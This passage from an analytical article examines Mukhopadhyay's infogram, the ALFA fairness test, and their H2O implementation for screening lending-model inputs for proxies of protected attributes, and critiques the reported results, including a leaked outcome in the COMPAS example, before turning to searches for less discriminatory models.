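| A | 10% | Repaid | 72 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 7.17 |
| A | 10% | Defaulted | 8 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.68 | −5.42 |
| A | 40% | Repaid | 12 | 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.49 | −5.83 |
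| A | 40% | Defaulted | 8 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.32 | 10.58 |
| B | 10% | Repaid | 45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 11.84 |
| B | 10% | Defaulted | 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.32 | −6.61 |
| B | 40% | Repaid | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.32 | −9.66 |
| B | 40% | Defaulted | 20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 13.56 |

The last column adds up to about 15.6 bits, or 0.078 per applicant, the same figure as before. The score helped on average, but some rows are negative because it was misleading for some people, such as the eight members of group A who defaulted despite a score of 10%.

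Mukhopadhyay tested the estimator on the coin-toss case, with 500 simulated records and 50 repetitions. The average estimate was 0.994 bits against a true value of 1. When he made *Y* an unrelated coin toss, the average was 0.002 against a true value of 0. Both cases are easy because they have only one input and one protected attribute, each with two possible values.

His theoretical justification is less secure. Other researchers have proved that, under general conditions, the error rate of gradient boosting approaches the lowest possible as the data grow, and Mukhopadhyay infers that its probability estimates must be sound too. But an error rate depends only on whether each probability falls on the correct side of 50%, while the estimator uses the probability itself. In credit data, where most people's default risk is far below 50%, a model can have close to the lowest possible error rate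 and still estimate the probabilities poorly. An analyst should check that both classifiers are calibrated before trusting the result.

The procedure also evaluates the models on the records that trained them. A flexible model can use an extra input to fit those records more closely even if the input is pure noise, which pushes the estimate above zero. Mukhopadhyay offers a significance test that partly corrects for this. It is a bootstrap, which compares the real estimate with estimates from simulated data, and its starting assumption is that the input adds nothing to the protected attributes:

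1. Take each person's probability of default from the model trained on the protected attributes alone.
2. Draw an artificial outcome for each person with that probability, like tossing a weighted coin. By design, the input has no influence on these outcomes beyond its link with the protected attributes.
3. Estimate the conditional mutual information again, using the artificial outcomes.
4. Repeat this 500 times or so. The p-value is the share of simulated estimates that are at least as large as the real one.

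Overfitting inflates the simulated estimates as well as the real one, so the comparison remains reasonable. However, the test takes a lot of computation because each simulated dataset needs two new models. Testing a single input with 500 repetitions requires 1,000 fits.

The same procedure works when *X* and *S* are whole blocks of variables. For example, Mukhopadhyay used it on data from 150 breast cancer samples to test whether adding 200 measurements of one type of molecule and 142 of another to 184 measurements of a third type helped to classify tumours. The estimated gain was 0.019 bits, with a p-value of 0.50, so he found no evidence that the extra measurements helped.

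### The core infogram finds redundant inputs

Mukhopadhyay defines two versions of the chart. The core infogram does not use protected attributes. It aids interpretability by helping an analyst cut a long list of inputs to a few that each contribute something.

The infogram's horizontal axis is relevance, which measures how much a model relies on an input. With gradient boosting, an input gains relevance when the trees use it to split the records and the split separates the outcomes well. The vertical axis is net information, *I*(*Y*; *X*ⱼ | all other inputs), which measures what input *j* adds when the model already has all the others. Mukhopadhyay divides each axis by its largest value, so the top input on each axis scores 1.

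He illustrates the difference with 500 simulated records and 50 inputs. Two of the inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, determine the chance that the outcome occurs, through the log-odds

3 sin(*X*₁) − 2*X*₂.

Another 47 are random noise. The last, *X*₅₀, equals 2*X*₁ − *X*₂ plus noise. It has no influence of its own, but it tends to rise when *X*₁ rises and *X*₂ falls, which is also when the outcome tends to become more likely. Mukhopadhyay calls it an "imitator". Gradient boosting ranked *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₅₀ as the important inputs, and the ranking did not distinguish the imitator from the other two. The core infogram did distinguish it, because *X*₅₀ adds no information once *X*₁ and *X*₂ are available. It appeared far to the right of the chart but near the bottom.

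The rejection zone is an L-shaped band along the left and bottom edges, which Mukhopadhyay makes 0.1 wide. Inputs in the vertical arm have little relevance, and inputs in the horizontal arm are relevant but redundant. Inputs outside the band are called "core" inputs.

Under this definition, the infogram can reject useful inputs that are close substitutes for each other. If a lender's data contain both monthly and annual income, each adds nothing once the other is present, so both have zero net information and land in the rejection zone, even if income is the best predictor available. *Admissible Machine Learning*, the user guide for the machine learning library H2O, warns analysts not to use the infogram to remove correlated columns. The guide gives no reason, but the risk of losing both columns is a good one.

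### The fair infogram looks for proxies

A proxy resembles an imitator, except that it imitates a protected attribute. If postcode predicts default only because it reveals race, it adds nothing once race is available. The fair infogram therefore keeps relevance on the horizontal axis and replaces net information with the safety index,

*F*ⱼ = *I*(*Y*; *X*ⱼ | *S*),

where *S* contains all the protected attributes together. Mukhopadhyay again divides by the largest value, so that the safest input scores 1.

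Suppose the bank also records postcode, and every member of group A lives in one postcode and every member of group B in another. Postcode on its own carries 0.009 bits about default, because the groups default at different rates. Given the group, it carries none, so its safety index is 0. The bank's score carries 0.078 bits given the group, the highest of any input, so its index is 1. Postcode's index would still be 0 if it matched the group for only 90% of people, as long as the mismatches were unrelated to default.

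Real inputs usually fall in between, and Mukhopadhyay treats admissibility as a matter of degree. He also warns against discarding a highly predictive input just because it falls in the L, since its use may be lawful and only experts and courts can decide that. He thinks the statistician should flag the input for investigation. The index measures what an input adds beyond the protected attributes, so an input can score well and still reveal a lot about a person's group.

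The same L-shaped band applies, with low relevance on the left and low safety along the bottom. According to the function's reference page, *H2O Infogram*, an input is admissible in H2O if it exceeds 0.1 on both axes, and the analyst can change either threshold. Mukhopadhyay does not derive the 0.1 threshold from any legal or statistical standard.

Because of the scaling, a threshold of 0.1 means a tenth of the best input's value. If the strongest input carries 0.2 bits of information beyond the protected attributes, the threshold is 0.02 bits. If the analyst removes that input and the next best carries 0.05 bits, the threshold drops to 0.005, and an input that failed before may now pass. H2O also reports the raw values, so analysts can check for this.

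H2O also ranks the inputs by their distance from the chart's bottom left corner, so an input can rank high even if the threshold rejects it. For example, an input with a relevance of 1 and a safety index of 0.05 fails the threshold but ranks above one that scores 0.6 on both. The pass or fail column is a safer guide than the ranking for a lender worried about proxies.

The results also depend on which attributes the analyst lists as protected. In the Taiwan credit data, Mukhopadhyay treats gender and age as protected. The H2O guide uses the same data and adds marital status, which ECOA also protects. The two analyses selected the same inputs, but the index does not account for an attribute missing from the list or the data. US lenders outside the mortgage market usually have to estimate race before they can include it.

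### What the chart costs to compute

The Taiwan data have 23 inputs, so protecting gender and age leaves 21 candidates. The analyst first trains one model on the protected attributes alone, which gives the denominator for every candidate. The analyst then trains 21 models, each using one candidate and the two protected attributes, and one further model for the relevance scores. The total is 1 + 21 + 1 = 23 fits, and 21 of them train quickly because they have only three inputs each.

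The core infogram takes about the same amount of computation. One model uses all 23 inputs, and 23 more each leave out a different input. The full model can also supply the relevance scores, so 24 fits are enough.

The infogram takes far less computation than training 40,000 random forests, but it produces only a list of inputs. The builder must still train a model on them and measure its accuracy and adverse impact ratio. The reduction in computation also depends on skipping the significance test. With 500 repetitions for each of 21 candidates, the bootstrap Mukhopadhyay describes would need 21,000 fits, about half as many as the search he criticises. The score table in H2O relies on the thresholds and does not include p-values.

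### Building models from the admissible inputs

Mukhopadhyay calls the resulting models "FINE", for fairness, interpretability and efficiency. The simplest is a shallow decision tree trained only on the admissible inputs. On the Taiwan data, the infogram selected two of the 21 candidate inputs, the customer's repayment status in each of the last two months. The tree has four decision points, and a lender can print it on one page and read the reasons for a refusal from an applicant's path through it.

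A larger model can also use the same inputs. Mukhopadhyay notes that combining hundreds of trees would improve accuracy slightly, but he considers such models too opaque for banks. The H2O guide lets the user choose the type of model and gives an example with gradient boosting. Screening makes a model easier to understand by reducing its inputs, but the builder must still choose a readable form.

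His second design, called FINElasso, replaces the yes-or-no threshold with a sliding penalty. A lasso is a regression that charges the model for every coefficient it uses, so that weak inputs drop out. FINElasso charges more for unsafe inputs. In the version for yes-or-no outcomes, it chooses the coefficients *β* that minimise

Σᵢ [ −*y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*β*) + log(1 + exp(*x*ᵢ·*β*)) ] + *λ* Σⱼ *w*ⱼ|*β*ⱼ|,  with *w*ⱼ = 1 / *I*(*Y*; *X*ⱼ | *S*).

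The first sum runs over the training records and is small when the model fits them well. The second sum is the penalty. It runs over the inputs, and *λ* sets its overall strength. Suppose one input carries 0.08 bits of information beyond the protected attributes and another carries 0.008. Their weights are 12.5 and 125, so a coefficient of the same size adds ten times as much to the penalty for the less safe input. An input that carries no information beyond the protected attributes has an infinite weight and cannot enter the model.

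Both the preprint and the journal version have a minus sign before the penalty. This must be a mistake, because subtracting the penalty would reward large coefficients on the least safe inputs, the opposite of what Mukhopadhyay intends. Standard lasso software avoids the problem because it adds the penalty, and it accepts a separate weight for each input. The inputs also need a common scale. Otherwise the penalty on income would depend on whether the lender records it in dollars or thousands of dollars.

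FINElasso treats an input just below the threshold almost the same as one just above it, which suits the idea that admissibility is a matter of degree. Unlike exclusion, it does not guarantee that unsafe inputs stay out of the model, because one that predicts well enough to outweigh its penalty is kept.

The same is true of Mukhopadhyay's version of the random forest. An ordinary forest picks a few inputs at random at each branching point, with equal chances, and splits on the best of them. His version picks each input with probability *F*ⱼ / Σ*F*, where *F*ⱼ is the input's safety index. With three inputs whose safety indices are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the chances are 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. The least safe input appears less often, but a forest with hundreds of trees, each with many branching points, will still use it somewhere. It is also as hard to interpret as any other forest, so this version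 addresses fairness but not interpretability.

### The ALFA test

Once a builder has chosen the admissible inputs, Mukhopadhyay proposes using them to audit decisions. His measure, which he calls the ALFA test, for "admissible fairness", is

*α* = *I*(decision; *S* | admissible inputs).

The statistic *α* measures how much race, sex or age helps to predict the decision among people who have the same admissible characteristics. The estimator is the one described above, with the variables in different roles. One classifier predicts the decision from the admissible inputs, another predicts it from the admissible inputs plus the protected attributes, and *α* is the average log ratio of their probabilities. A value near zero indicates that similar applicants receive similar decisions. The bootstrap gives a p-value, and the measure handles several protected attributes and more than two possible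 decisions at once.

Mukhopadhyay explains that holding all the inputs constant, not just the admissible ones, can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses applicants by race and its data include a postcode that matches race exactly. Given the postcode, race adds nothing to the prediction, so the measure would be zero and the lender would appear fair. He calls this the "shielding effect". The ALFA test avoids it by not holding proxies constant.

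The test can also use past outcomes instead of a model's decisions. It then estimates how much the protected attributes add to prediction beyond the admissible inputs, which Mukhopadhyay interprets as the accuracy a builder gives up for fairness. If several outcomes could be the target, he suggests choosing the one with the smallest *α*. For instance, a lender might compare *α* for a single missed payment with *α* for a loan it had to write off.

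Mukhopadhyay's clearest illustration is graduate admissions to two departments at Berkeley in 1973. Overall, 37% of the women and 50% of the men were admitted, an adverse impact ratio of 0.74. Within each department, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men, 68% against 63% in one and 35% against 33% in the other. The overall gap arose because 375 of the 400 women had applied to the more selective department, compared with 417 of the 977 men. With department as the admissible input, *α* is 0.0003 bits with a p-value of 0.715, and he concludes that there is no evidence of direct discrimination. This conclusion depends on accepting department as a legitimate factor. If the university had steered women towards the selective department, holding department constant would hide the discrimination.

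The ALFA test can reveal that a model relies on something outside the admissible list, but it cannot detect a disparity that comes from the list itself. If a model uses only admissible inputs and always gives the same decision to people with the same inputs, *α* must be zero because those inputs determine the decision. For example, the bank that approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B on the basis of its score would pass the test with an *α* of zero if the score counted as admissible, even though its adverse impact ratio is 0.625.

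### The infogram in H2O

The infogram became part of the H2O library in January 2022, as Kurka (2022) announced in *H2O Release 3.36 (Zorn)*. H2O.ai, the company behind the library, supported Mukhopadhyay's research, and the journal version lists it among his affiliations.

An analyst gives H2O's infogram function the data and the outcome. If the analyst also names protected columns, the function produces a fair infogram; otherwise it produces a core infogram. Gradient boosting is the default classifier, and the alternatives include random forests, neural networks and a simple linear model. By default, the function evaluates only the 50 most important inputs and calculates their scores on the training data. If the analyst supplies separate validation data, H2O produces a second table, and large differences between the two tables suggest that the classifiers have overfitted.

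H2O can also train a series of models, lowering the thresholds each time to admit more inputs. For a fair infogram, it then tabulates each model's accuracy and adverse impact ratios. This brings back some of the trial and error that Mukhopadhyay wanted to avoid, but the search is short and ordered, and when a ratio drops from one model to the next, the builder knows which inputs were added.

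## What models built from screened inputs have achieved

Mukhopadhyay tried the infogram on data about credit cards, income, marketing, crime and cancer. For each dataset he built a small model from the few inputs that passed the screen, and most of these models predict about as well as much larger ones. The evidence on fairness is thinner, because he does not report an adverse impact ratio for any of the models.

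| Data | Inputs kept | Model | Accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 2 of 21 | Tree with four decisions | 82.65% | 77.9% |
| Census income | 4 of 10 | Tree | 83.5% | about 75% |
| Loan marketing | 2 of 10 | Logistic regression | 91% | 90.4% |
| Reoffending in Florida | 2 of 14 | Tree | 93% | 54.9% |
| Prostate cancer | 5 of 6,033 | Tree with two decisions | 95% | 51% |

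### Small models against their baselines

The Taiwan tree uses only whether a customer paid on time in each of the last two months. Its accuracy is 0.35 percentage points below the 83% that Yeh and Lien's neural network reached. On a test set of 6,000 customers, the size Yeh and Lien used, accuracy varies by about half a point by chance, so the two models are practically level. Both are only about five points above the baseline. The customers in the data already held cards, so the bank had a record of their payments. A lender assessing a new applicant would need a credit bureau's record instead.

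Accuracy also does not reflect a limit of the small tree. Its four decision points lead to five end points, so it can give at most five different risk estimates. That may be enough to reject the riskiest applicants, but it is crude for a lender that sets interest rates by risk. Mukhopadhyay gives no AUC for the tree and no approval rates for men and women. The lack of approval rates is odd because Hall (2019), working with the H2O.ai team, had already published a worked disparate impact analysis of a boosted model on the same data.

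The marketing result is the weakest. A bank offered a personal loan to 5,000 customers, and 480 accepted. Predicting that nobody would accept is right 90.4% of the time, so the model's 91% is a gain of 0.6 points, or 30 customers in 5,000. The model is

log-odds of accepting = −6.13 + 0.04 × income in thousands of dollars + 0.06 × monthly card spending.

A customer with no card spending would need an income of about $153,000 for the model to predict a chance of acceptance above 50%. A marketing department would rank customers and contact those most likely to accept rather than use a 50% cutoff, and only a ranking measure such as AUC could show how well the model ranks them.

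The medical results are better, and they come from the core infogram, which does not use protected attributes. The prostate data contain 6,033 gene measurements for 102 people, 52 of them with tumours. A tree with two genes was right more than 95% of the time, against 75% for gradient boosting on all the genes and about 78% for a lasso. When each gene was tested separately, these two ranked 5,383rd and 1,228th, so a conventional screen would have discarded both. On breast cancer data, a logistic regression with three inputs reached 96.5%, within the 95% to 97% range of the large models.

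The prostate figure may be unreliable because Mukhopadhyay describes choosing the genes before setting aside a random 20% of people for testing. If he used all 102 people to choose the genes, the selection drew on data from the people in the test group. Repeating the selection within each training group would avoid this problem.

### The reoffending result is a leak

The 93% for reoffending is not a real result. The task was to predict whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years of receiving a COMPAS score. The infogram selected two columns, "event" and "end", and the tree built on them had an AUC of 0.92.

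Mukhopadhyay notes that ProPublica, which compiled the file, did not define these columns, and neither does the front page of its *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. He inferred from an older study that "event" marked a crime during some earlier period and "end" gave the number of days under observation. He was right about "end", but his mistake about "event" matters.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes following each person from the day of the score until a new offence or 1 April 2016, whichever came first, and leaving out time in jail. D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm*, a rerun of that analysis at Berkeley, feeds "start", "end" and "event" into a survival model, which here estimates the time until a new offence. "End" is the day observation stopped, and "event" records whether the person had committed a new offence by then.

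The first five records in the file fit this reading exactly. *Auditing the COMPAS Score*, a teaching exercise, prints them, and QuantEcon's *Case Study* loads the file from the web address that Mukhopadhyay gives for his data. Two of the five people have no event, and their "end" values, 1,174 and 1,102, are the numbers of days from their scores to 1 April 2016. Two more have "end" values of 327 and 63, the days on which they went into custody. The fifth has an event on day 159, and the outcome column shows a new offence within two years.

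Anyone with an event before day 730 has therefore reoffended within two years, and anyone whom ProPublica observed past day 730 without an event has not. The two columns leave the outcome uncertain mainly for people who went to jail early. One of the five has no event by day 63, but the outcome column still lists a new offence within two years. Cases like this probably explain why the tree is not always right. No judge could use the tree, since neither column exists when the judge decides.

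The infogram does not protect against this error and tends to make it worse. A leaked outcome predicts very well, even among people of the same race, sex and age, so it has both high relevance and a high safety index. Because the chart divides by the largest value, a leak also pushes legitimate inputs towards the rejection zone. If the leaked column carried 0.7 bits, an input would need 0.07 bits to pass, and a defendant's number of past offences might well fall short.

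Honest predictions on these data are much less accurate. In ProPublica's counts, 3,251 of 7,214 people reoffended, so always predicting "no" is right 54.9% of the time. Treating a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending is right for 4,716 people, or 65.4%. A regression on age and number of past offences reached 67% in *Auditing the COMPAS Score*. The more useful figure from Mukhopadhyay's work is the 72% that his small tree reached on another version of the data, with 10,747 records and 22 inputs. He describes this as close to the best known result.

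Even the baseline accuracy, achieved by predicting that no one reoffends, is uncertain. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica kept defendants with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended but dropped them if they had not. Correcting this lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and raises the baseline to 63.8%.

### The mortgage example

H2O's user guide, *Admissible Machine Learning*, gives an example in which screening has a measurable drawback. The task is to predict which of about 93,000 US mortgages from 2018 were high-priced, meaning their annual rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above that of similar loans. The infogram kept three of seven inputs: the loan amount, the home's value and the loan-to-value ratio. It rejected income, the debt-to-income ratio, the loan term and the length of any introductory rate.

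With gradient boosting, AUC fell from 0.835 on all seven inputs to 0.814 on the three. With H2O's automated model building, which tries many types of model and keeps the best, it fell from 0.850 to 0.826. In both cases the three-input model wrongly ranks about two more pairs of borrowers in every hundred. The guide gives no disparity figures for this comparison, so a lender cannot tell whether, or by how much, using fewer inputs would reduce disparity.

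Screening inputs for fairness may add very little. According to the guide, all four rejected inputs had low predictive value, so screening for relevance alone would have kept the same three. In a run that protected race and sex, income passed the safety threshold with an index of 0.15 but was rejected because its relevance was 0.03.

In a run of H2O's tool for training a series of models on the same mortgage data, the type of model affected the gaps between groups at least as much as the screening did. The run produced 84 models with different numbers of inputs and divided the chance of avoiding a high-priced loan for each combination of race and sex by the chance for white men. Cutting the inputs from seven to six to five lowered the worst-off group's ratio from 0.77 to 0.75 to 0.74 in one blend of models, but raised it from 0.73 to 0.74 to 0.76 in another. One boosted model with five inputs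 reached a ratio of 0.807 and an AUC of 0.837, while its counterpart with seven inputs reached 0.799 and an AUC of 0.843. In the five-input model, the worst-off group was Black women, 69% of whom avoided the high-priced label, compared with 85% of white men.

### The income tree's fairness score

The census example is the best evidence for the fair infogram. The data cover 45,222 people from 1994, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000. Mukhopadhyay protects age, gender, race and marital status. The infogram kept capital gains, capital losses, occupation and education, and it flagged "relationship", a person's role in the family, such as husband, wife or child. That column predicts income well, largely because it reveals gender and marital status. Trees with and without it were both about 83.5% accurate.

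Mukhopadhyay then used the ALFA test to compare the two trees. The tree without "relationship" scored 0.00042 bits (p = 0.95), and the other scored 0.195. He concludes that the tree without "relationship" is less discriminatory and can safely go into production.

The first score, 0.00042, is just estimation error, because the tree uses only admissible inputs and *α* is always zero for such a model. A tree built on "relationship" alone would also have an *α* of zero if "relationship" were on the admissible list.

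The score of 0.195 shows that the second tree uses information from outside the list. The tree's builder already knew this, but such a score could help an auditor who can see a model's decisions but not its inputs. Neither score measures how many women and men each tree classes as high earners.

Mukhopadhyay also applied the test to the real incomes and got 0.13 bits, about a sixth of the uncertainty about who earned more than $50,000. Some of this may well reflect discrimination, but the test cannot separate it from the effects of experience or working hours. The result is therefore not the strong evidence of historical bias or discrimination that he takes it to be. Age is one of the protected attributes, and a 50-year-old usually earns more than a 22-year-old with the same degree and occupation. The dataset also records weekly working hours, but they are not among the four admissible inputs.

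### What a high safety index can hide

The mortgage and census examples don't show whether a high safety index goes with a small gap between groups. An invented case shows that it need not. Take 100 applicants from each of two groups, and let the input *X* be whether an applicant has a savings account. In group A 80 people have one, and in group B 40 do. Suppose everyone with an account repays and everyone without one defaults, so that *Y* = *X*.

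Given the group, *X* removes all the remaining uncertainty about repayment, which is 0.72 bits in group A and 0.97 in group B, or about 0.85 on average. No input could remove more, so the scaled safety index is 1. But a bank that lends to everyone with an account approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.5. The input also reveals a good deal about group membership, since guessing A for people with an account and B for the rest is right 70% of the time.

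Mukhopadhyay could fairly defend this bank only if *Y* is repayment. The bank would then be lending to exactly the people who will repay, the gap would reflect a real difference, and a court might accept the practice as a business necessity. But in his own illustration of a bank, Mukhopadhyay defines *Y* as whether the bank approved or denied the loan. If loan officers used to approve everybody with a savings account for no good reason, *Y* would again equal *X*, and the infogram would class having a savings account as the safest input in the data.

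The index also errs in the other direction, because an input can score low just for being a weak predictor, even if it has no connection with any protected attribute. This may be why the infogram rejected education and family size as unsafe in the marketing data, where it compared them with income. Mukhopadhyay warns that using them could discriminate against minority applicants, but he doesn't report how much they reveal about age or postcode, the two attributes he protected. Education passed the same screen in the census data, where the protected attributes and outcome were different.

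The last problem comes from his coin-toss simulation, in which *Y* equals *X* in one group and the opposite of *X* in the other. The input's safety index before scaling is its conditional mutual information of 1 bit, the highest possible value. But *X* alone predicts *Y* no better than a guess, so it is useless to a lender that may not use the group in its model. It helps only a model that treats the two groups in opposite ways. A relevance score from a model without the protected attributes would reject *X*, but not an input that has some value alone and much more in combination with the group.

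### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Information theory has a way to keep these cases apart, called partial information decomposition. It divides what an input *X* and a protected attribute *S* reveal about an outcome into parts. Redundant information is available from either of them. Unique information is available from only one. Synergistic information appears only when one has both. The parts are linked by two equations:

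*I*(*Y*; *X*) = unique to *X* + redundant

*I*(*Y*; *X* | *S*) = unique to *X* + synergistic

The second line is the safety index before scaling. It excludes the redundant part, which the input shares with race or sex, and includes the synergistic part, which is useful only when race or sex is known. The table gives the split in bits for the savings account, the coin toss and the earlier postcode that matched the group exactly.

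| Input | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Safety index before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode that matches the group | 0 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings account | 0.846 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.846 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The index gives the correct result for the postcode. It gives the savings account a high score that does not reflect the 0.125 bits, and it gives the coin toss the highest score of all. An analyst who wanted to measure the information an input adds by itself would use the unique part.

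These three cases are easy because some of the parts must be zero. In general there are more unknown parts than equations, so solving for them requires a further definition. A common one sets the unique information in *X* to the smallest value that *I*(*Y*; *X* | *S*) could take in any population with the same relationships between *Y* and *X* and between *Y* and *S*. For the coin toss, one such population consists of three unrelated tosses, in which *X* adds nothing, so its unique information is zero.

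Sanghamitra Dutta and co-authors built fairness measures on this decomposition. Roughly, they measure how much a decision reveals about the protected attribute that the admissible inputs do not already reveal, and they count only the unique part. The ALFA test also counts the synergistic part, which can produce a false alarm. Suppose half of each group has high ability, scored 1, and half has low ability, scored 0, but a badly designed test adds one point for everyone in group A. A bank subtracts the extra point and approves everyone with high ability, so half of each group gets a loan. But among people with an uncorrected test score of 1, everyone from group B is approved and everyone from group A is refused, so if the uncorrected score is the admissible input, *α* is 0.5 bits. The ALFA test would flag the bank for correcting a bias. The unique information is zero, because approval reveals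 nothing about the group.

Counting only unique information also has a drawback, since it can miss discrimination. A bank that approved high-ability people from group A and low-ability people from group B would also approve half of each group, and the unique information would again be zero. This is plain disparate treatment, and the ALFA test would detect it if ability were the admissible input. The two banks differ in why they treat the groups differently, and Dutta and her colleagues proved that no measure computed from observed data alone can handle every such case, so one also needs to know what causes what.

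### Which inputs count as legitimate

In the Berkeley admissions data, the choice of accepted inputs makes a large difference. The overall ratio is 0.74, but Mukhopadhyay proposes averaging the ratios within departments instead, weighting each by the department's number of applicants, which gives 0.93.

The overall figure divides the women's rate by the men's, but the two department figures mistakenly divide the men's rate by the women's. Dividing the women's rate by the men's throughout gives department ratios of 1.08 and 1.06, which average about 1.07, not 0.93, which wrongly suggests that women were slightly behind. The correction slightly strengthens his conclusion that there was no bias against women within departments.

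The verdict depends on whether department is a legitimate input, and the infogram does not help decide that. Once gender is known, department provides about 0.05 bits of information about admission, so it easily passes the safety test. The admissions table would look the same whether or not the university had steered women towards the more selective department. Lenders face the same question when one group applies more often for a product with a higher refusal rate.

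Mukhopadhyay answers such objections by saying that admissibility is a matter of degree and that experts should review flagged inputs. Expert review works well for inputs that the chart wrongly rejects, such as a family-size column that turns out to be harmless. It helps much less with inputs that the chart wrongly accepts, such as the savings account and the leaked "event" column, because nobody has a reason to review them. Experts would need to examine the accepted inputs too, which is not much work when there are only two or three.

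In causal methods of choosing inputs, the analyst first draws a diagram of what influences what and judges which routes from the protected attribute to the outcome are acceptable. Another input may enter the model if it reveals nothing about the protected attribute beyond what the accepted inputs already show. This tests the link between the input and the group directly, so the savings account would fail unless the analyst had accepted it and could defend that choice. The weakness is that the result depends on the diagram, which two honest analysts may draw differently.

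### Whether removing proxies helps

In *How To Identify Less Discriminatory Lending Alternatives and Why the Search Matters*, Tobias Schaefer and Dmitry Lesnik argue that dropping suspect inputs one at a time usually produces models that are either much less accurate or barely less biased. The article comes from RMA, a trade association for bank risk managers. For example, dropping annual income might shrink the gap between groups considerably, but income is also one of the better predictors of repayment. Schaefer and Lesnik offer no data, and both have ties to Stratyfy, a company whose modelling method the article recommends as an alternative. The mortgage runs fit their pattern fairly well, but the "relationship" column in the census data is a counterexample.

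An input can be both a proxy for a protected trait and a legitimate predictor. In a hiring example from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a method that removes everything related to race would also remove an applicant's degree and lose a good deal of accuracy. Using the degree may be lawful if it is relevant to the job. The institute describes a training method that keeps such inputs.

It is difficult to keep the degree as an input without letting it stand in for race. Suppose past hiring scores gave 2 points for a degree and 1 point for being white, and that 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants had degrees, with equal numbers of white and Black applicants. A regression that includes race recovers the 2 and the 1. If the analyst deletes race, the weight on the degree rises to 2.42, because the degree picks up part of the reward for being white. Deleting the degree as well would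 remove the 2 points that have nothing to do with race. A better remedy, which requires race data during training, is to include race in the regression and then give every applicant the same average value for race when scoring them. This leaves the degree with its proper weight of 2.

### An experiment that would settle it

All of the infogram's results above come from its inventor, whose research H2O.ai supported, or from H2O itself. None of them compares the fair infogram with the obvious simpler alternative, which is to keep the same number of inputs and choose them by relevance alone. An independent team could make that comparison on the mortgage data, which record race and sex, and on several other datasets. It would train the same types of model on four sets of inputs:

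- all the unprotected inputs
- the inputs that pass the fair infogram
- an equal number of inputs with the highest relevance
- an equal number chosen at random

The team should first remove any column that a lender could not have had on the day of the decision. It would then need to select the inputs within each training sample, set every cutoff to approve the same share of applicants, and report the AUC, adverse impact ratios and error rates for each group on fresh data. Simulated data would also help, because the team would know which inputs were proxies and could count how many the chart missed.

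If the infogram's models had clearly smaller gaps than the relevance-only models at the same AUC, that would justify using the safety index. If the gaps were about the same, the infogram would still be a convenient way to find a short list of inputs, but its fairness axis would add nothing. A fifth arm, in which the team used the same amount of computing to train many models on all the inputs and kept the fairest accurate one, would test Mukhopadhyay's larger claim that screening inputs is better than searching among models.

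## Training many models and keeping the least discriminatory

The practitioner who trained 40,000 random forests to find a fair one had good reason to expect success, because many models usually predict about equally well while treating individuals and groups differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption, common among lenders, that a prediction problem has one best model and any step towards fairness must therefore reduce accuracy. They argue that if a lender's model has a disparate impact, another model with the same accuracy and a smaller disparity almost always exists.

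A lender is unlikely to find that model by accident, because training optimizes only for accuracy. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to make lenders search for less discriminatory algorithms before they use a model that disadvantages a protected group. They place the duty on the lender because it has the data, staff and computers for a search, which refused applicants usually lack. Under their definition, a less discriminatory algorithm must meaningfully reduce the gap in approval rates and perform as well as the original model.

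### Why near-ties arise

Suppose the best achievable model is wrong about one person in ten. In a group of ten people, ten models can each be wrong about a different person, and all of them are 90% accurate. The possibilities multiply with more people and more mistakes. The bank in the earlier example was wrong about 55 of 200 applicants, and there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose which 55.

Two equally accurate models can approve groups at different rates, depending on which applicants they misjudge. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. One model approves 20 men who would default and refuses 20 women who would repay, so it approves 70 men and 30 women. Another wrongly approves 10 people and wrongly refuses 10 in each group, so it approves 50 men and 50 women. Each model makes 40 mistakes in 200 decisions, so both are 80% accurate.

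These counts prove only that equally accurate models can produce different outcomes. A lender may not be able to build every such model, because a real model has to work from the applicants' data. Showing that fairer models can be built requires training them.

Developers get different models when they make different choices about questions with no single right answer, such as which inputs to include, which type of model to use, or how deep to let the decision trees grow. Models also vary by chance, because the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, can determine which records go into the training data and which inputs each tree in a random forest considers. Even ordinary regression, which has exactly one solution for a given dataset, gives a different answer when the training records change. Black and colleagues describe model building as a tree in which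 each choice leads down one branch, so a developer who makes each choice once ends up with only one of the possible models.

Black and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data there would be one optimal model. Lenders have limited data, so several models often perform equally well. Black and colleagues cite a test by Amanda Coston and co-authors on criminal-risk data, which found models that were within 1% of the original model's accuracy and had a gap in selection rates between racial groups more than 10% smaller.

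### How to run a search

A careful search has five steps:

1. Divide the data into training data, validation data for comparing the models, and test data that nobody looks at until the end.
2. Decide how much accuracy the lender would give up, before seeing any results.
3. Train many candidates with different seeds, inputs and settings.
4. Measure each candidate's accuracy and approval gap on the validation data. Discard the candidates outside the tolerance and choose the one with the smallest gap.
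5. Measure the chosen model and the original once on the test data. Adopt the new model only if it is still accurate enough and still has a smaller gap.

Suppose the original model has an AUC of 0.780 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.70, and the lender allows a loss of 0.005 in AUC. A candidate with an AUC of 0.777 and a ratio of 0.78 qualifies, but one with an AUC of 0.768 and a ratio of 0.90 does not, although it is much fairer. The tolerance can therefore matter as much as the number of models trained. Black and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent when the organisation could use either without noticing a difference in its operations.

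The lender needs race and sex data, or estimates of them, to measure the gaps, but does not use them in training. Black and colleagues consider it legally safer to keep them out.

### The selection trap

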